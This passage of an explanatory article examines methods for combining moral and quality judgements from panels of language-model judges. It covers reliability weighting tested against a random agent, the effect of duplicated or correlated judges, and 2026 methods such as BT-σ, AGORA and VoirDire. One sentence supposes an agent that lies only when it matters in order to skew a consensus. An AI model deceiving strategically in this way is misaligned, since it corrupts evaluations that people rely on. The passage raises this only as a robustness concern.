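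To test the method, the researchers added a fake model that scored every case 0 or 1 at random. They then measured how well each model's verdicts matched the collective ones, using F1 scores out of 100.

| | Justice | Virtue | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average: best real model | 74.5 | 67.0 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| Plain average: random agent | 80.9 | 72.0 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 75.2 |
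| Estimated reliability: best real model | 88.7 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Estimated reliability: random agent | 55.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 41.8 |

Under plain averaging, the random agent matched the collective verdict better than any real model did. When each agent's reliability was estimated, adding the random agent changed the real models' F1 scores by less than 0.1. The random agent gives 0s and 1s at about the same rates to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so its scores barely affect the odds that a behaviour is acceptable.

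The average did badly because the real models' scores bunch near the middle. If the four real scores average between 0.375 and 0.625, a 0 from the fifth agent brings the overall average below 0.5 and a 1 brings it above, so the random agent alone decides the verdict. The median would have limited this effect, as would a majority vote, where a fifth agent can only break ties. The researchers tested neither. A random agent is also fairly easy to detect because its errors follow no pattern. An agent with a consistent bias, or one that lies only when it matters, would be a harder test.

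The researchers also compared the collective verdicts with human judgements of 400 dilemmas, but only from the deontological and utilitarian perspectives. Agreement was highest in the cases that people rated totally moral or totally immoral.

| Cases included | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Totally moral or immoral | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| Also moral or immoral | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Also slightly moral or immoral (all 400) | 56.3% | 60.8% |

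With only two possible verdicts, 56% is not far above chance. The researchers do not report how often plain averaging agreed with people, so the study shows that the method resists a random agent but not that it gives better verdicts.

### Is distance from the consensus an error?

The researchers say they seek coherence rather than correctness, because social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. They distinguish plausible alternative views from systematic divergence that probably reflects a misunderstanding. That distinction is reasonable, but the estimation procedure cannot separate the two, because it assumes one hidden answer per question and treats all departures from that answer as noise or bias.

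If an agent usually approves of behaviour that the others condemn, step 3 gives it a higher mean for unacceptable behaviour than for acceptable behaviour, so its approval counts as evidence against an action. This would be sensible if the agent's scores were reversed by mistake, but it is a poor way to treat an agent that holds a minority moral view.

Low agreement can also simply reflect how neutral scores are classified. When the researchers counted scores of exactly 0.5 as unacceptable, Llama 2's F1 score was only 37.7 for deontology and 41.6 for utilitarianism. When they counted those scores as acceptable, the figures rose to 56.6 and 65.6. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore seems to have come from neutral scores, which the researchers think Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to give.

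To reduce disagreement, the researchers retrained Llama 2's internal representation of the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" to match the consensus. This raised its F1 scores to 59.0 and 49.8. They regard such an improvement as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, but training a model to imitate a consistent target should raise agreement whether or not the target is right. When the panel consisted of four Llama models, retraining slightly lowered the retrained model's agreement, which the researchers attribute to the panel's weak consensus.

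Ten further cases show how hard it is to say who is mistaken. Ten annotators from Asia and ten from Europe judged them, and the two groups reached different verdicts on three. On three others, the groups agreed with each other but not with the models' consensus. In one of these, a man had given his nephews a games console, then traded it away because they were neglecting school. Both groups found this acceptable and the models did not. The researchers suggest that the models can offer a valuable alternative perspective in such cases. A single model that differs from the other models might also offer one.

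Two checks help separate error from dissent. The first is to repeat a case, because a random agent will contradict itself and a principled dissenter should not. The second is to test simple cases where everyone who accepts a rule agrees, because an agent that misapplies the rule should fail on those too. If an agent passes both checks and still disagrees, its distance from the consensus is a weak reason to reduce its weight, at least when the purpose is to represent plural values.

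### Copies and shared biases

Copies of an agent count as extra votes under both score-based and rank-based rules, so they can change the winner without adding a new judgement. In the running example, adding a second copy of Fairness changes the raw totals to 25.7 for P, 25.0 for R and 18.0 for Q, so P wins instead of R. Adding two copies of Loyalty changes the Borda winner from Q to R, with 6 points for R, 5 for P and 4 for Q. Diversity weights can reduce the influence of exact copies, but they can also treat agents with opposite views as duplicates.

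The expectation-maximisation method is vulnerable too, because multiplying the curves treats each score as independent evidence. A single score of 0.7 from GPT-4o mini gives a probability of 0.89, and adding a copy of the model with the same score would raise it to 0.98.

Different models can behave like partial copies if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct answer. If k judges have an average correlation of c between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

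k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

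Choosing models from different developers helped little, since the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different developers. Asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. Apart from one unstable method, reweighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent panels, even when the weights used the correct answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same in labelling products for online shops, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still did better than each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel did either no better than its best judge or clearly worse.

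These calculations correlate the agents' errors, so they need correct answers. On a contested moral question, two agents may agree because they share a bias or because they share a value, and their scores look the same either way.

### Recent work on panels of model judges

Three methods from 2026 estimate how far to trust each judge on a panel. Their tests mostly concern the quality of summaries, chat responses and translations, not moral questions.

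Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use comparisons. Each judge gives a probability that text i is better than text j, and their method, BT-σ, models it as

1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ) / σ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the qualities of the two texts and are the same for all judges, while each judge has its own σ. A judge with a large σ gives probabilities near one half even when the texts differ a lot in quality, so it has little influence. The method estimates the qualities and every σ together, without human labels.

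The tests of BT-σ used eight small open models as judges. On 1,600 news summaries, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 for averaged probabilities, 0.494 when all judges had the same σ, and 0.505 for BT-σ. The best single judge reached 0.504, but identifying it would require human scores. On chat responses, the three methods reached about 0.546, 0.585 and 0.598. On both tasks, BT-σ also did slightly better than a version that used human labels to calibrate each judge's probabilities.

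Judges with a small σ had fewer cycles in their preferences. Qian and colleagues argue that a consistent minority can therefore get a high weight even if it disagrees with the rest. This is plausible if the other judges are noisy. But because the formula uses the same qualities for all judges, a judge that reverses an order the others consistently agree on will fit badly and get a large σ, much as a random judge would. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent majority with a shared bias can distort the result, and that nothing in unlabelled data distinguishes it from a majority that is right.

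Ahn's AGORA is a score-based method that estimates where each judge places the boundaries between ratings and how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality. It weights each judge roughly in proportion to the square of that sharpness. Ahn tested it on 100 random panels of five judges drawn from ten models. On the full datasets, AGORA agreed with human ratings better than the plain mean did, with rank correlations of 0.568 versus 0.543 for summaries, 0.729 versus 0.703 for chat responses and 0.439 versus 0.434 for translations. On samples of only 50 items, its correlation was still 0.009 to 0.027 higher than the mean's.

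Ahn's results include a second version of AGORA that used only whether each judge had rated one item higher than, lower than or equal to another. Its correlations on the full datasets were 0.558, 0.705 and 0.363, all lower than those of the version that used scores. The score version also used each item's ratings on related qualities, but it still did better when these were left out. The differences were tiny on the small samples and large only for translations. For these tasks, the distances between ratings contained some useful information once the method had corrected for how each judge used the scale.

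Like BT-σ, AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share. Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that, in a simple model, one can never tell from scores alone whether judges agree because a text is good or because it is, say, long. Their score-based method therefore rewrites some of the texts to change their length or formatting but not their content, and has the same judges score both versions. If the scores change, the judges are responding to something irrelevant. The method shrinks the part of the scores that changes and gives less weight to judges that are sensitive to the rewrites.

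VoirDire did better than every method it was compared with on 11 of 12 datasets. Its largest gain was in predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, where its average error was 0.51, against 0.69 for the best alternative and 1.09 for plain averaging. In choosing the best of several responses on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, its accuracy was 65.8%, against 60.5% for the best alternative and 59.6% for plain averaging. The exception was a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, where it reached 73.9% and the best alternative 74.7%. This dataset is arguably the closest of the 12 to a moral task. The method needs some human labels to choose its settings and the types of rewrite.

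The same experiment could be useful for moral agents. A designer could change the tone of a dilemma or the names in it and check whether the scores change. But someone has to decide which changes are morally irrelevant, and agents with different values may disagree about that. If a rewrite turns the colleague who made the mistake into a stranger, Fairness's scores should perhaps stay the same, while Loyalty's could reasonably change.
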